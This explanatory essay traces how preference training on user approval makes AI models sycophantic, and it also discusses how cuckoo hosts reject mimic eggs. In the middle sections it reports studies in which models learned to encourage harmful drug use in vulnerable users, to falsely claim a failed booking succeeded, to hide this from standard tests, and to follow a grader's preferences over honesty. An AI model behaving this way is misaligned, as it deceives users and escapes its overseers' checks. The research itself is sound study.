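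A slight preference can still have a large effect under strong optimization pressure. Chatbot Arena's votes are close to the split in the poem example. When only one of the two answers agreed inappropriately, voters chose that answer 55.3% of the time. If a reward model learned exactly that preference, inappropriate agreement would rise from 20% of answers to about 47% at a β of 6. With Community Alignment's split of 50.4%, the same β would raise it only to about 22%. The choice of raters could therefore matter more than the amount of training.

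This calculation attributes the whole gap to agreement, though some of it may come from other qualities that agreeable answers share. Even then, training could still teach the assistant to agree. As Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature that accompanies preferred answers even if that feature didn't influence anyone's choice.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw a small difference grow in this way when they trained copies of a small Llama model using AI judges in place of people. The judges' instructions stressed either one of 20 values, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. After 10 training steps, models whose judges stressed the value agreed inappropriately 0.34 points more often than models whose judges stressed the opposite. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points and still growing. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage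 sycophancy, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

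## Does preference training make assistants more flattering or more social?

Most of the preferences in the datasets are slight, so their effect on an assistant depends on how far training amplifies them. Released models had become fairly relationship-seeking by 2025, but comparing them can't measure this amplification because companies change many things between releases. Better evidence comes from changing only what training rewards, or from testing one model before and after each training stage.

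### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update because it had made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

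OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, each with a weight the company chooses. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and so probably amplified the shift.

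This could happen without any change in what users like. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing answer, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 1.5 points above the correction. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the correction leads by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If each signal has half the weight, the agreeing answer leads by 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and training will make agreement more common.

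OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The A/B test relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These capture much the same approval that the new signal rewarded, so the test was poorly suited to showing that approval had become a bad guide.

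OpenAI had better access to the facts than anyone else, and its explanation fits the mathematics of selection. But it called that explanation an early assessment, and neither account compares the update with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs signal. The first account also describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of OpenAI's training, so such feedback doesn't always produce a model like this one.

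### Training on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of comparison that the GPT-4o accounts lack. People who use the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to an answer, though only about one answer in a thousand gets one. Researchers at Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart, then used it to train a large Llama model.

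They trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts. Training also rewarded helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3) in all three. It repeatedly picked the best of four answers and adjusted the model toward those picks, with a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The researchers assigned the versions to real users at random and collected at least a million prompts for each.

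| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Answers containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, though the length of answers hardly changed. When a user expressed gratitude, the version trained without hearts wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a version trained on hearts wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation.

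People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to receive one. The models learned this association, and the version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. In one example, a model trained on hearts replied to a greeting by saying it had been nice to chat. Meta presumably didn't want its chatbot to end conversations early, but goodbyes scored well in training, much as the striped red rod drew pecks from gull chicks.

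This experiment is the most direct evidence that training on approval increases social cues. Real users rewarded a cheerful manner, the researchers trained a model on those rewards, and it became more cheerful than an otherwise identical one. However, the effect is small in absolute terms, since a 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The result for the middle version is also weaker than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user may send many.

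A heart is also an unusually affectionate form of approval. Han and colleagues chose it partly because it tended to go with encouraging answers, so one would roughly expect training on it to produce a warmer model. A rater who compares two answers for helpfulness might reward warmth much less. Companies still have a commercial reason to train on hearts. Users who hearted a 10 percentage point larger share of answers on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in their second week.

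It is less clear whether users were worse off. Helpfulness and safety scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, but the helpfulness scores came from another reward model, not from users. The reward model for hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so it did little to reward accuracy.

### When a few users reward harm

Han and colleagues trained on the reactions of a whole population, whose members may want very different things. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated what happens when some users reward answers that harm them. They had language models play the users and give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then trained a small Llama model on the feedback over several rounds.

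In one scenario, a simulated user tells a chatbot therapist that they want to do something destructive, such as take drugs, and likes answers that encourage them. In another, the assistant tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. The original model behaved well in almost every case. When all the users rewarded bad answers, it learned within a few rounds to encourage the drug use and to say that the failed booking had succeeded.

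Most people would not reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy scenario with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. The susceptible users' profiles contained signs that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model could still learn to single them out when the profiles lacked those signs. The reweighting formula predicts this targeting because it applies to each prompt separately. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks similarly develop different calls for fairy-wren and thornbill hosts.

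A company might not notice such a model. After training with 2% susceptible users, it scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results:

- Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.
- Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, however, the assistant stopped lying about the ticket and learned to talk the user out of the trip.

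The experiment shows what training can do if a few people like such answers. It can't show that real people reward them, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would like. Targeting is also less of a risk with paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer and can learn only what works on raters in general. But ChatGPT's thumbs and Meta's hearts come from users, whose messages can reveal a great deal about them.

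### How warmth can bring agreement with it

If training on approval makes an assistant warmer, the warmth may lead to other traits. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to be warmer without using approval as a training signal. They instructed GPT-4o to make the answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained the models on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning.

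The warm models' error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 11.9 points when the user said they were sad. All but the smallest model did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the models had mostly not become less capable.

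As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, which suggests that the warm style, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

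The warm models may have learned more than friendliness. An earlier version of the work, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which required GPT-4o to preserve every factual detail but also to acknowledge and validate the user's feelings. A model trained on thousands of such answers might learn to validate beliefs as well as feelings. Replies can be warm and still disagree, as in the experiments that varied tone and approval separately, but the training examples may have included few such replies.

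The study shows that one social cue can increase another, regardless of what first made the assistant warm. If cheerfulness learned from hearts works the same way as warmth learned from rewritten answers, Meta's most cheerful version should also have agreed with more mistakes. Testing Meta's three versions on questions with false premises would show whether it did.

### Following the grader

A model trained on approval might just pick up habits that happened to score well, such as cheerful wording. Or it might develop a general tendency to do whatever it has learned the grader likes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this tendency in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They used four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

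A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as the users and the grader prefer the same thing. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the two copies then wrote different code, the difference showed whose preference the model followed.

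The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during the run. When the documents instead described conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and European law, the results changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at learning from documents of any kind.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. When the training documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time. When they said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late checkpoint had already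 broken the promise about 87% of the time before training on any documents, so most of the gap between its two results came from it becoming more honest when the grader rewarded honesty.

The documents described an automated code grader, not human judges, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. But a similar tendency in a model trained on human judgments would make flattery harder to remove. Such a model might flatter only people it had learned to treat as liking flattery, and answer candidly in any test that appeared to reward candour.

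### How much sycophancy is there before the preference stage?

The experiments so far show what certain kinds of training can do. They don't show where the sycophancy of ordinary assistants comes from. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined three families of small open models whose developers have released a checkpoint from each training stage. They tested every checkpoint in three ways:

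- SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user disputes it.
- A set of opinion questions, from work by Perez and colleagues, measures how often the model takes the user's side, with 50% as the neutral point.
- *ELEPHANT* measures social sycophancy, such as validating the user or avoiding direct advice.

The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after the preference stage.

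| Test | SmolLM3 (3B) | OLMo 3 (7B) | Tülu 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Opinions | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| *ELEPHANT* | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

In every comparison, the fine-tuned model already had at least 92% of the preference-trained model's score. The preference stage raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in another four. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of only about 0.3 points. Social sycophancy, by contrast, rose by 27 to 35 points during the earlier stages.

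This is strong evidence against the idea that sycophancy in these models began with the preference stage. That stage may still have had an effect, because the average hides differences between model families. OLMo 3's score rose on all three tests, while SmolLM3's rose on none. OLMo 3's tendency to take the user's side also rose by 11.7 points in a later stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. That increase didn't require anyone's approval, and neither did training a small model to copy users' suggestions in arithmetic.

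Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity linked to agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly the training examples activated it. Fine-tuning examples activated it about as strongly as preference examples in two model families and somewhat less in OLMo 3. Because there were 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, the researchers conclude that fine-tuning exposes a model to more sycophancy than preference training does.

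The difference between the preferred and rejected answers matters most in preference training, and that comparison misses it. In all three families, the preferred answers were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones. The data therefore slightly favoured sycophancy, in line with the audits of human preference datasets. Other qualities of the preferred answers, such as accuracy, may have cancelled the effect in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3.

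The result is limited as evidence about human approval because large commercial models wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had already been through preference training. A small model that imitates their answers could inherit sycophancy that human approval had produced in them, and it would show up at the fine-tuning stage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. As a first check, they scored a separate collection of human preferences from Stanford, which activated the direction less than either kind of training data did. This is slight evidence against human judgments as the original source of the sycophancy, but it isn't direct evidence about the judgments used to train the commercial models.

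The stage-by-stage scores also don't separate preference training based on human choices from training based on AI judges' choices. Where AI judges chose between the answers, the scores reflect the judges' preferences, which can favor flattery more than people's do.

### Two ways of giving in

Other researchers have traced sycophancy to pretraining, fine-tuning or the preference stage. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that these researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five families on multiple-choice questions. In some tests, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question, and in others the user objected after the model had answered.

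Counting how often a model changes its answer mixes up how far the user's claim moves it with how sure it was beforehand. Yao and colleagues measured these separately. A model's lead is how far it favours its own answer over the one the user suggests, in log-odds, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion takes away. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if

push ≥ lead

Suppose a base model's answer has a lead of 1 and a user's remark pushes the model by 2 toward another answer, so it switches. If a later version has a lead of 5 and the same remark pushes it by 4, it keeps its answer. Counting changed answers would make the later version look less sycophantic, although the remark moved it twice as far. In the experiments, training after pretraining increased the lead by a factor of about 2 to 20.

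Every base model already deferred to claims placed before the question, and gave more weight to some sources than to others, such as a professor over a stranger who is almost always wrong. The researchers made ten such comparisons on four datasets for each base model and the finished models trained from it. The same source had more influence before and after training in 196 of 200 cases. Much of the effect did not depend on the source, since merely mentioning that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor saying that B was the answer.

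Models began giving in to objections later in training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Finished models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they were least sure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were surest of. When the user instead named a different answer, models trained beyond the base stage switched to it 61% to 100% of the time. When the same words came before the question, they changed only 12% to 52% of these models' answers.

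This second behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu 3, it was strongest at that stage and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Yang and colleagues also found that preference training lowered Tülu 3's score for abandoning correct answers but raised the score of OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. The effect of preference training on this kind of sycophancy therefore seems to depend on the developer's recipe and data.

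The two studies still conflict about base models. In Yang and colleagues' test, base models abandoned correct answers more often than fine-tuned ones did. But Yang and colleagues' objections included invented arguments and citations, and some came before the question, so the test may have partly measured deference to a claim. Yao and colleagues objected without giving the model a reason to change its answer. Their main experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, and longer conversations might produce different results.

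Both studies also focus on agreement. *ELEPHANT* covers emotional validation, but neither study measures praise, cheerfulness or displays of affection, which are closer to what changed when Meta trained on hearts. Preference training could make an assistant more effusive while barely changing how much it agrees with users. The stage studies are therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that preference training causes sycophancy than against the claim that it can make assistants more social.

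### Rubrics and user profiles

Some of the agreement that looks like a product of human approval comes from other sources, such as the rubric, the written instructions for what an AI judge should reward. In Meta's experiment with AI judges, rubrics that stressed values such as supportiveness produced about two-thirds of the 2.95-point gap, and rubrics that stressed the opposite values produced the rest.

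The rubrics show how this came about. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write criteria for each value and didn't mention sycophancy. For "social harmony", Claude wrote that the judge should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For "supportiveness", which produced the largest difference at 6 points, the criteria rewarded answers that validated the user's views. A company could write similar instructions with good intentions and make its assistant more sycophantic, even if none of its users or raters liked flattery. The researchers picked the values for this effect, so the experiment can't show how often it happens in practice.

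Information about the user can also increase agreement without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 finished models on messages that invited undeserved agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the messages' supposed author. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Every model became more agreeable, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't explain the effect. The effect shrank to about 3.9 points when a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message.

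Assistants that remember their users build profiles of this kind themselves. OpenAI likewise reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Someone who finds an assistant more agreeable after months of use may therefore be noticing the effect of what it has stored about them rather than a change in its training. The profiles in the experiment described invented people, and real memories may be patchier and have less effect. The researchers also tested only finished models, so preference training may have made those models so responsive to a profile.

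## How do hosts detect and reject mimics?

Training can make an assistant more agreeable, so the people who use or test one need ways to notice when this has happened. Host birds face a similar problem with brood parasites such as cuckoos, and biologists have measured how well many of the hosts' defences work. A host can stop a cuckoo when the adult approaches the nest, after she lays her egg, or after the chick hatches.

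### Attacking the adult

Many hosts mob adult cuckoos, approaching them closely, calling and sometimes attacking. Reed warblers snap their bills and give rasping calls. In *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences*, Thorogood and Davies (2016) report that at Wicken Fen, a wetland in eastern England, mobbing cuts the risk of parasitism to about a quarter in places where trees let cuckoos watch the nests. But a cuckoo looks like a hawk and may need only ten seconds at a nest to lay, so a warbler has little time to decide whether to risk an attack.

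Warblers also learn from their neighbours. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, report that about 30% more pairs mobbed a cuckoo after watching neighbours mob one. Some warnings work between species. *Learned use of an innate sound-meaning association in birds* (2025) describes 21 host species, separated by about 53 million years of evolution, that make similar whining calls at their brood parasites. Birds approach quickly when they hear the call, even if it comes from a species on another continent. This response is innate, but birds learn when to make the call.

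Mobbing can also attract cuckoos and predators, so whether it is worthwhile depends on which other animals hear it. In Hungary, the alarm calls of great reed warblers attracted cuckoos (*Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention*). In another population, reed warblers that defended their nests more fiercely lost more of them to predators, which cancelled the benefit of the defence (*Evolutionary significance of antiparasite, antipredator and learning phenotypes of avian nest defence*).

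### Why a near-perfect match still fails

After a cuckoo lays in a host's nest, the host can still detect and reject the egg. Even if it looks like a typical egg of her species, she can compare it with her own eggs. These may have a signature, which is a pattern that is consistent within one female and differs between females. Suppose a host species has ten equally common types of egg, and each female always lays the same type. Even if cuckoos lay the same ten types in the same proportions, a cuckoo that chooses nests at random will match the host's type only one time in ten.

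In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) studied a similar case in southern Zambia, where the African cuckoo parasitises the fork-tailed drongo. Drongo eggs range from white to reddish-brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched, and cuckoo eggs cover the same range. The researchers sometimes overlooked a cuckoo egg until it hatched.

In a model of bird vision, the average background colours of cuckoo and drongo eggs differed by 0.12 "just noticeable differences", and birds should be unable to detect any difference below 1. Of four measures of pattern, only the share of the egg covered by markings differed significantly, and it was slightly higher for cuckoo eggs. A statistical classifier using colour and pattern correctly identified 65% of cuckoo eggs and 67% of drongo eggs, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

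The researchers then swapped one egg in each of 114 drongo nests for an egg from another drongo, as a stand-in for a cuckoo's. The drongos rejected 76 of these eggs and accepted 38, although the researchers had chosen close matches where they could. The best predictor of rejection was an overall distance that combined five measures of pattern, and no single feature explained the decisions well. A large difference in any of the five could therefore lead a drongo to reject an egg.

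To estimate what happens to real cuckoo eggs, Lund and colleagues paired drongo and cuckoo eggs at random 1,000 times and used the experimental results to predict each outcome. They predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of the cuckoo eggs. When they removed the signatures by giving every drongo the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg, predicted rejection fell to 35.9%. The cuckoos still mimicked the drongo population as well as before, so the difference came from the variation between individuals.

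The 93.7% rejection rate is a prediction rather than an observed rate, and it relies on only 28 cuckoo eggs. The model also explained only about 30% of the variation in the drongos' decisions. In addition, the researchers found cuckoo eggs in 17.3% of the 196 drongo nests they monitored. If drongos had already rejected 93.7% of the eggs laid, cuckoos must have laid nearly three eggs for every nest. More likely, the drongos had yet to reject many of the eggs, or the true rate is lower. The contrast between the two simulations is more reliable because both used the same cuckoo eggs and rejection model.

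### Varied eggs or fine discrimination

A host can catch more foreign eggs by laying more distinctive eggs or by rejecting smaller mismatches. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2011) compares these defences in three small African warblers. At the Zambian study site, the cuckoo finch parasitises two of them, the tawny-flanked prinia and the red-faced cisticola. The researchers combined ten measures of colour, brightness and pattern into one score for how much two eggs differ, then tested the birds with eggs from other nests of their own species.

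| Host | Average distance between eggs in the population | Distance that triggers rejection | Predicted rejection of cuckoo finch eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 0.651 | 0.467 | 49% |
| Rattling cisticola | 0.461 | 0.374 | not parasitised at the site |
| Red-faced cisticola | 0.381 | 0.283 | 52% |

The trigger is the distance that three quarters of the rejected eggs exceeded. Prinias tolerate larger mismatches, but their eggs vary so much that a cuckoo finch egg differs from the clutch by 0.625 on average. Red-faced cisticolas reject smaller differences, and the cuckoo finch eggs they face are closer matches, with an average distance of 0.471. The predicted results are almost the same for both, so egg variation and fine discrimination can substitute for each other. But only seven cuckoo finch eggs were available for the red-faced cisticola, and three species are too few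 to establish a general rule.

Hosts can also make their eggs distinctive by combining features unpredictably. Suppose eggs come in three background colours, three sizes of marking and three levels of contrast. If each colour always goes with the same markings and contrast, there are only three kinds of egg to mimic, but if the features vary independently, there are 27. In *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021) report that parasitised species have less predictable combinations than unparasitised ones, although their individual features don't vary more.

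A host benefits from such combinations only by using several cues at once. In Spottiswoode and Stevens's experiments, colour accounted for 38% of the explained variation in the prinias' decisions, and three pattern features accounted for the rest. Prinias relied on the features in which cuckoo finch eggs differed most from their own. Red-faced cisticolas used colour only when the contrast of the markings also differed a lot. Using more cues makes eggs harder to mimic, but it also gives the host more ways to mistake an unusual egg of her own for a foreign one.

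### What does the host compare the egg with?

A host could reject whichever egg looks different from the rest, or compare each egg with an internal standard, which biologists call a template. Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, distinguished between these possibilities by adding foreign eggs to some nests before the host had laid any. The warblers rejected all 12 plain budgerigar eggs and 10 of 12 with painted spots. With no eggs of their own to look at, they must have been using some kind of template.

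The template was not very precise. Yan and colleagues also put eggs from other Oriental reed warblers into 30 nests at different stages of laying, and the birds accepted all of them. The birds may recognise their species' eggs rather than their own. If so, a cuckoo could fool them by matching the species' typical egg, which would not work on drongos. Or they may notice small differences but tolerate them to avoid throwing out their own eggs. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations or show whether the template is innate or learned.

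Looking for the odd one out has a different weakness, because which egg looks odd depends on the other eggs in the nest. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* reports that great reed warblers use both methods. When most of the eggs in a nest were poor imitations, a warbler could reject a single good imitation because it was in the minority.

### When is an odd egg worth rejecting?

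A host that notices an odd egg can't be sure that it is foreign, since her own eggs vary a little. She needs an acceptance threshold, a degree of mismatch above which she rejects an egg. If the threshold is too low, she throws out her own eggs, and if it is too high, she raises parasites. In *The Evolution of Conspecific Acceptance Thresholds*, Reeve (1989) argued that the best threshold depends on how often an animal meets those it should accept and those it should reject, and on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

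Suppose an odd-looking egg appears in 90% of parasitised nests and 10% of unparasitised ones. Rejecting a parasite saves four chicks, and rejecting one of the host's own eggs by mistake loses one. The table shows what happens in 1,000 nests if every host rejects the odd egg.

| | 2% parasitism | 10% parasitism |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitised nests with an odd egg | 18 | 90 |
| Clean nests with an odd egg | 98 | 90 |
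| Chicks saved | 72 | 360 |
| Chicks lost by mistake | 98 | 90 |
| Net result | −26 | +270 |

At 2% parasitism, accepting the egg is better, even though it is nine times as common in parasitised nests as in clean ones. At 10%, rejecting it is much better. The balance tips at about 2.7%. More generally, if *p* is the share of parasitised nests and *L* is how many times more common such an egg is in parasitised nests than in clean ones, then rejection is worthwhile when

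4 × *p* × *L* > 1 − *p*

At 2% parasitism, *L* has to exceed 12.25, so a host should reject only eggs that look very foreign. At 10%, *L* has to exceed only 2.25, so much smaller mismatches justify rejection.

Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik (1996) concluded in *Recognition errors and probability of parasitism* that whether a reed warbler should reject a well-matched cuckoo egg depends on how often it makes mistakes and how likely parasitism is. A decline in cuckoos at Wicken Fen later provided a natural test, as parasitism fell from 24% of nests in 1985 to 1% in 2012. Thorogood and Davies found that the warblers there rejected 31 of 42 model eggs that looked unlike their own in 1985–86, but only 11 of 59 in 2012. The share of pairs that mobbed a model cuckoo also fell, from 96% in the 1980s to less than half. Mobbing of jays and sparrowhawks didn't change, so the birds had not just become less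 aggressive.

The decline was probably too fast for genetic change alone, and individual warblers adjust their behaviour to signs of danger. In 1985–86, only 1 of 25 pairs rejected a model egg that resembled their own, but 9 of 23 did when the researchers first placed a model cuckoo at the nest. In the example above, seeing the cuckoo would raise *p* for that nest and so lower the threshold. But the threshold may not explain the whole decline. A plainly foreign egg should be worth rejecting even when cuckoos are rare, unless the warblers often mistake their own eggs for plainly foreign ones. Thorogood and Davies suggest that many of the later birds had never learned that cuckoos were a threat.

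By 1997, seeing a model cuckoo no longer made the warblers more likely to reject eggs. Later, when about 5% of nests were parasitised, Thorogood and Davies tested whether a warning from neighbours would restore the effect. They showed 82 pairs a model of a cuckoo or a harmless parrot at their own nest, and another model on a neighbour's territory, where they played recorded mobbing calls. They then painted spots on one of the pair's eggs. Rejection rose only when the pair had seen a model cuckoo in both places. In a second experiment, with 32 pairs, warblers were less likely to reject the egg after seeing the cuckoo twice at their own nest than after seeing it once there and once at a neighbour's.

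Either clue alone could be a false alarm, since a cuckoo near a neighbour's nest may never visit this one, and a cuckoo at this nest may leave without laying. The two together are better evidence that a cuckoo has laid here. Only 14 pairs rejected an egg in the first experiment and 8 in the second, but the results of both were in the same direction.

Hosts also sometimes examine a foreign egg and then keep it. *Relationships between egg-recognition and egg-ejection in a grasp-ejector species* cites work on rufous-tailed scrub robins, which can easily lift an egg out of the nest. In 55% of cases, the females pecked the experimental egg but didn't remove it. A host that accepts an egg may therefore still have noticed something wrong.

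If a host can change only its threshold, making fewer mistakes of one kind means making more of the other. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (Dixit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a host that partly escapes this trade-off. The eggs of the zitting cisticola, another host of the cuckoo finch, fall into six categories. They are blue or white, with markings that are small or large and pale or dark, but no eggs have large dark markings. A female's eggs all belong to one category, so she can reject eggs from any other category with little risk of rejecting her own.

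In 90 experiments, the cisticolas rejected 51 of the 52 eggs from a different category and accepted 35 of the 38 from their own. They rejected one of their own eggs by mistake. If the six categories were equally common, a parasite laying at random would match the host's category about 17% of the time. Dixit and colleagues used real cuckoo finch eggs to predict that zitting cisticolas would accept 15.2% of them and prinias 34.7%.

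The prediction for prinias also shows how rough such estimates are, since Spottiswoode and Stevens's earlier model implied that prinias accept about half. Because the study compared only four species, something else about zitting cisticolas could explain their success. The researchers think this is unlikely because keener eyesight, for example, should reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

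### Throwing out the chick

In *Ejecting chick cheats*, Grim (2011) argues that chick rejection by hosts seemed rare partly because few researchers had looked for it carefully. Biologists had long believed that hosts that reject eggs almost never reject chicks, however strange the chicks look. The clearest exceptions are gerygones, small Australian songbirds that raise the little bronze-cuckoo. Two research teams filmed gerygones removing living cuckoo chicks from the nest. In one study, the parents did this almost as soon as the cuckoo hatched, before it could destroy their brood, and made no mistakes. The other team recorded some errors. Both studies were small, and Grim notes that researchers still need to rule out that the parents were removing sick chicks, as many birds do.

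Gerygones accept natural cuckoo eggs, so the chick is their first chance to remove the parasite from the nest. The cuckoo's eggs are dark and hard to see in the gerygones' domed nests, which may protect them more than any resemblance to the host's eggs.

Superb fairy-wrens instead abandon the nest, using a learned call as one of their cues. *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk* describes the call as a "password" that fairy-wren embryos learn in the egg. After hatching, the chicks include it in their begging, and the parents listen for it to decide whether to feed or abandon the brood. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo hatchlings already start with a fairy-wren's begging call, so a call common to all fairy-wrens would not help parents tell them apart from their own chicks. A password that differed from nest to nest would be harder to copy, for the same reason that an egg signature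 is.

### Defences that need no recognition

A host can also discriminate against parasites by responding to something that usually accompanies parasitism, such as a visit from a cuckoo or a nest with only one chick, without recognising the egg or chick as foreign. Grim calls this discrimination without recognition.

Common redstarts in Finland may desert their nests when they see a cuckoo laying there. Samaš, Rutila and Grim (2016), in *The common redstart as a suitable model to study cuckoo-host coevolution*, followed 569 nests in which cuckoos had a chance to lay, over 11 breeding seasons. The redstarts never threw out a real cuckoo egg, but they deserted 18.6% of the nests where a cuckoo had laid, compared with 5.6% of unparasitised nests and 1.4% of those where the researchers had added an egg themselves. Evidently an unfamiliar egg didn't make them leave, and the researchers suggest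 that they had seen the cuckoo laying. The comparison can't prove this, because cuckoos chose which nests to parasitise and may have favoured ones that the redstarts were more likely to desert anyway.

Other hosts may reject chicks that need care for too long. Suppose a warbler's own chicks usually leave the nest after 12 days, and the parents abandon any brood still there after 15. A cuckoo chick that needs 18 days will starve, even if the parents never notice that it is the wrong size, colour or species. Better mimicry would not save it, though faster growth might. These numbers are invented, but Grim cites an experiment in which researchers changed how long hosts had to care for chicks, and treats length of care as one of the cues hosts can use.

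Such a rule can also make parents abandon their own young if bad weather slows the chicks' growth. It works late, after the cuckoo chick has destroyed the host's brood and the parents have fed it for two weeks. Abandoning it then only saves them the effort of feeding it for longer, and perhaps leaves enough of the season to nest again.

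## Why do many hosts still raise the parasite?

Reed warblers throw out many eggs that look unlike their own, but they keep feeding a cuckoo chick even when it weighs six times as much as they do. Dunnocks accept even the cuckoo's egg, which is pale brown with dense spots, though their own are plain turquoise. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, asks whether hosts behave this way because a defence hasn't evolved yet or because acceptance is a stable result of how the birds make decisions. The answer may differ between eggs and chicks, and between host species.

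### Learning the wrong chick

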